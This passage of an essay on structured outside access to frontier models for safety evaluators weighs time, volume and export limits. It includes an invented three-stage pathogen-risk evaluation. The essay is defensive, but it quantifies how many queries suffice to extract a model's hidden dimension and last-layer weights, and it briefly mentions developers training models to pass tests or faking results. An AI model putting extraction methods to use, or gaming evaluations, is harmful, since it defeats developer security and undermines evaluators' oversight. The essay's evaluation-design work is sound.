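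Tlaie and Farrell also preferred on-site evaluation, but in 2025 they called it "currently unfeasible" because they expected governments to resist foreign inspectors and saw no international body that could oversee them. They thought voluntary visits were possible, and these have since become much more ambitious. In October 2026, Anthropic opened its internal systems to METR's researchers (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). In November, OpenAI agreed to a six-week visit (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*) and a four-month stay by six evaluators (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Evaluators working inside a company could read logits on its own machines if their agreement allows it.

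A developer could also offer full logits for models it has retired. The nearest precedent is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but kept available to users. Logits from an old model would let researchers develop methods and check earlier results, and competitors would have less reason to copy the model because better ones exist. But the logits could still expose private training data, and they could reveal part of a newer model if it reuses the old model's last layer. They would also come too late to influence the decision to release the model.

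| Arrangement | Who sees the numbers | Storage | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Approved researchers | The researchers' own computers | Everything the interface returns |
| Secure remote environment | The evaluator's program, and the evaluator if the rules allow it | Isolated servers | Results that pass a check |
| Work on site or on company devices | Screened auditors | The developer's machines | Approved results, and whatever the auditors remember |
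| Expiring account | The account holder, until the expiry date | Depends on the interface | Everything the interface returns before that date |
| Full logits for retired models | Registered researchers, or anyone | The users' own computers | Everything |

### What a time limit achieves

The number of values a user can collect is

$$N = r \times v \times t$$

where $r$ is the number of requests per second, $v$ the number of values each request returns, and $t$ the time in seconds. A time limit restricts only $t$. Suppose an account allows ten requests a second to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The table shows how long the account holder needs to find the dimension.

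| What each request returns | Requests needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 4,097 | 7 minutes |
| Top-5 logprobs, with a logit bias that affects them | 4.2 million | 5 days |
| One score | 16.8 million | 19 days |

Someone with full distributions can also recover the last layer's weights, up to the usual unknown matrix, in the same seven minutes. A one-week limit would stop only someone who gets a single score per request. The EU Code's example of 20 business days, about four calendar weeks, would give even that person enough time.

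Expiry does help when a thief gets hold of an evaluator's account. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) drew on workshops with developers, evaluators and security experts, with support from Google. Its list of risks includes stolen credentials and access that stays open after an evaluation ends. In one of its examples, attackers in 2025 stole access tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts and used them to copy large amounts of customer data.

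At ten requests a second, a stolen key yields about 78 million written answers if it works for 90 days and nobody notices the theft, but at most 288,000 if it expires after eight hours. That greatly limits someone who wants to distill the model, and they can't use the expired key to copy the next version. But if the key returned full distributions, eight hours would still provide 70 times as many as extraction requires.

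### Limits on volume, export and persons

A limit on volume, such as the value budget described earlier, works no matter how quickly or slowly someone collects the values. But it is too strict for tests that need full distributions, because ten distributions would use up a budget of a million values. A limit on export allows these tests because the evaluator can use any number of values inside the secure environment and take out only the results.

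At four bytes per value, a million values take 4 megabytes, while extraction requires about 1.6 gigabytes of distributions. Tlaie and Farrell suggest restricting bandwidth, which would make large thefts slower and easier to notice. At a limit of 4 megabytes a day, copying the 1.6 gigabytes would take more than a year.

An export limit can't protect a secret as small as the hidden dimension, because an evaluator could calculate it inside the secure environment and remember it. The developer would have to rely on a confidentiality agreement and on checking which programs the evaluator ran.

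Restrictions on who gets access, such as background checks, make theft less likely but don't reduce what a dishonest evaluator or a thief could take. Hurel and colleagues give the example of Meta, which shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in 2023. The weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

### How short windows harm tests

A short access window can do more harm to an honest evaluator than to a thief whose program is already finished. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators need time to design tests for a particular model, fix errors and rerun the tests. An evaluator who finds a mistake in the scoring program on the last day may have to publish a doubtful result or nothing at all.

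Other researchers may also want to repeat a test long after the evaluator has left, so Bucknall and Trager want old model versions to stay available in the research interface. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the model's confirmed retirement date fell within two years of the paper's publication.

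A developer can avoid much of this harm by making the permission last longer than the key. The key could expire every eight hours and require a new login to renew, while the permission could last for months and cover reruns. Renewing the key must not refill the value budget.

### An illustration in three stages

The following invented example shows how these limits could work together. A non-profit tests an unreleased model for willingness to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen. It agrees with the developer that, for each request tested, the model should give harmful instructions less than once in a million answers. The permission lasts 90 days, and each key lasts eight hours. Before the tests begin, both sides sign these terms:

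| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text and stated confidence | One score for each supplied text | Full distributions in a secure room |
| Trigger | Start of the evaluation | Text can't show that the rate is below the limit | A forecast above 1 in 10,000 for the worst of a million prompts |
| Budget | 300,000 answers | 1 million scores | No limit inside, 1,000 numbers out |

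In stage 1, the evaluator asks 2,000 biology questions and has the model state its confidence in each answer. The stated confidence matches the share of correct answers well enough that the evaluator doesn't need logprobs to measure calibration. The evaluator also sends 500 dangerous requests 400 times each, and none of the 200,000 answers is harmful. This shows with 95% confidence that the average rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 67,000. Showing that even the average is below 1 in a million would take 3 million harmless answers, so the evaluation moves to stage 2.

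The evaluator now writes 20 harmful answers and scores each one after 10,000 different prompts, which uses 200,000 of its million scores. For each prompt, it adds up the 20 probabilities. One prompt in 100 reaches a total of $10^{-12}$, and one in 10,000 reaches $10^{-6}$, so the exponent halves when we look at prompts that are 100 times rarer. If it halves again for prompts 100 times rarer still, as the forecasting method described earlier assumes, one prompt in a million will reach $10^{-3}$, which is above the agreed trigger of $10^{-4}$.

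Those 20 answers cover only a few of the ways to word the instructions, so the true rate could be much higher. To estimate it, two of the evaluator's staff go to the developer's secure room and use amplification, which compares the model with a less safe earlier version. They need both versions' full distributions for 1,000 answers of 200 tokens to each of the 20 worst prompts. This comes to 800 billion values, or about 3.2 terabytes, all of which stay on the developer's machines. The staff leave with 80 numbers, which are the number of harmful answers, the slope, the estimated rate and its margin of error for each prompt.

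They estimate that the worst of the tested prompts produces harmful instructions once in 50,000 answers, 20 times the rate estimated from the scored answers. The developer retrains the model. The evaluator scores all the prompts again, bringing its total to 400,000 scores, and returns to the secure room to confirm that the rate is now below the limit. If access had lasted only one week, the evaluator would probably have found the problem too late to check whether the retraining worked.

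The developer's log records who connected, when, and how many values they received. A separate encrypted log contains the prompts, and an independent mediator holds the key. The mediator opens this log only if the counts suggest extraction or the two sides disagree about a result. The developer keeps the full distributions until the permission ends, in case the evaluator has to repeat a calculation, then deletes them.

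The evaluator may publish its conclusions, including the failure it found before retraining. The developer has ten business days to request the removal of weights, the hidden dimension or dangerous instructions, and the mediator settles disputes. The report marks every removal. It also lists the access the evaluator received and any request the developer refused. Apollo Research set a precedent for this last term when it secured OpenAI's agreement that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

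### Objections

Developers would still control access, since nothing in this design forces them to sign an agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Agreeing on triggers in advance at least prevents a developer from changing its mind when a test starts to look embarrassing. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over auditors' requests, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions from an unjustified refusal. These measures put pressure on a developer that already wants an audit, but a developer that doesn't want one will probably agree only if the law requires it or its customers demand it.

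Evaluators who depend on a developer's approval may also become less independent. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties, that people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and developers, and that standard terms keep companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Bucknall and Trager suggest that an independent organisation could manage access, but they warn that it might concentrate power in the leading companies. Such an organisation would still be better than letting each developer choose its own evaluators, provided that developers don't control its funding.

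Logging creates a conflict between security and good testing. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log sessions and review query patterns. Brundage and colleagues want to keep developers from seeing tests, because a developer could train its model to pass them. The encrypted log in the example only partly solves this problem, because the developer's servers must still read each prompt to score it. Until secure enclaves can run frontier models, the evaluator should save some prompts for the final check.

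Academic researchers could easily lose out. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) warns that structured access could deepen existing inequalities if it reaches only some institutions. Cost is also a barrier, as Brundage and colleagues estimate that even their lowest level of audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. For researchers who rely on ordinary accounts, Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that developers may suspend accounts used for safety tests and that few have an adequate appeals process.

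Small budgets of scores would help evaluators without adding much risk. With 10,000 scores, an academic group could run 2,500 four-option questions or 5,000 minimal pairs. A developer could give that many to each of 1,000 groups and a million to each of six larger evaluators. The total would be 16 million, below the extraction threshold of 16.8 million. The developer would still have to exclude models fine-tuned on private records, because a budget doesn't protect those records.

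Some researchers would rather focus on activations, which help much more than logprobs in tests for lies a model was told to tell. But activations are more dangerous to share. Bucknall and Trager note that someone with comprehensive access to them can approximately infer a model's weights without much difficulty. Scoring is cheaper to provide, easier to cap, and better suited to measuring the probability of a particular rare answer. A developer could offer scoring now and later use the secure room from stage 3 for work on activations.

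A related criticism is that evaluators see the model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose earlier in development. That is a good reason to give evaluators access to versions from different stages of training. The scoring interface would work on those versions too.

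Finally, a dishonest developer could return false numbers, which are hardest to detect for rare answers like those in the example. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, before each run to confirm that nobody has swapped the model file, but this doesn't show that customers get the same model. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a developer prove that it calculated a result correctly without revealing the weights, but Brundage and colleagues consider them too inefficient to use at scale. Running the tests on site makes cheating harder, because the evaluator can watch the computation and change the test without warning. An evaluator who has only remote scores should report very low probabilities as figures supplied by the developer.
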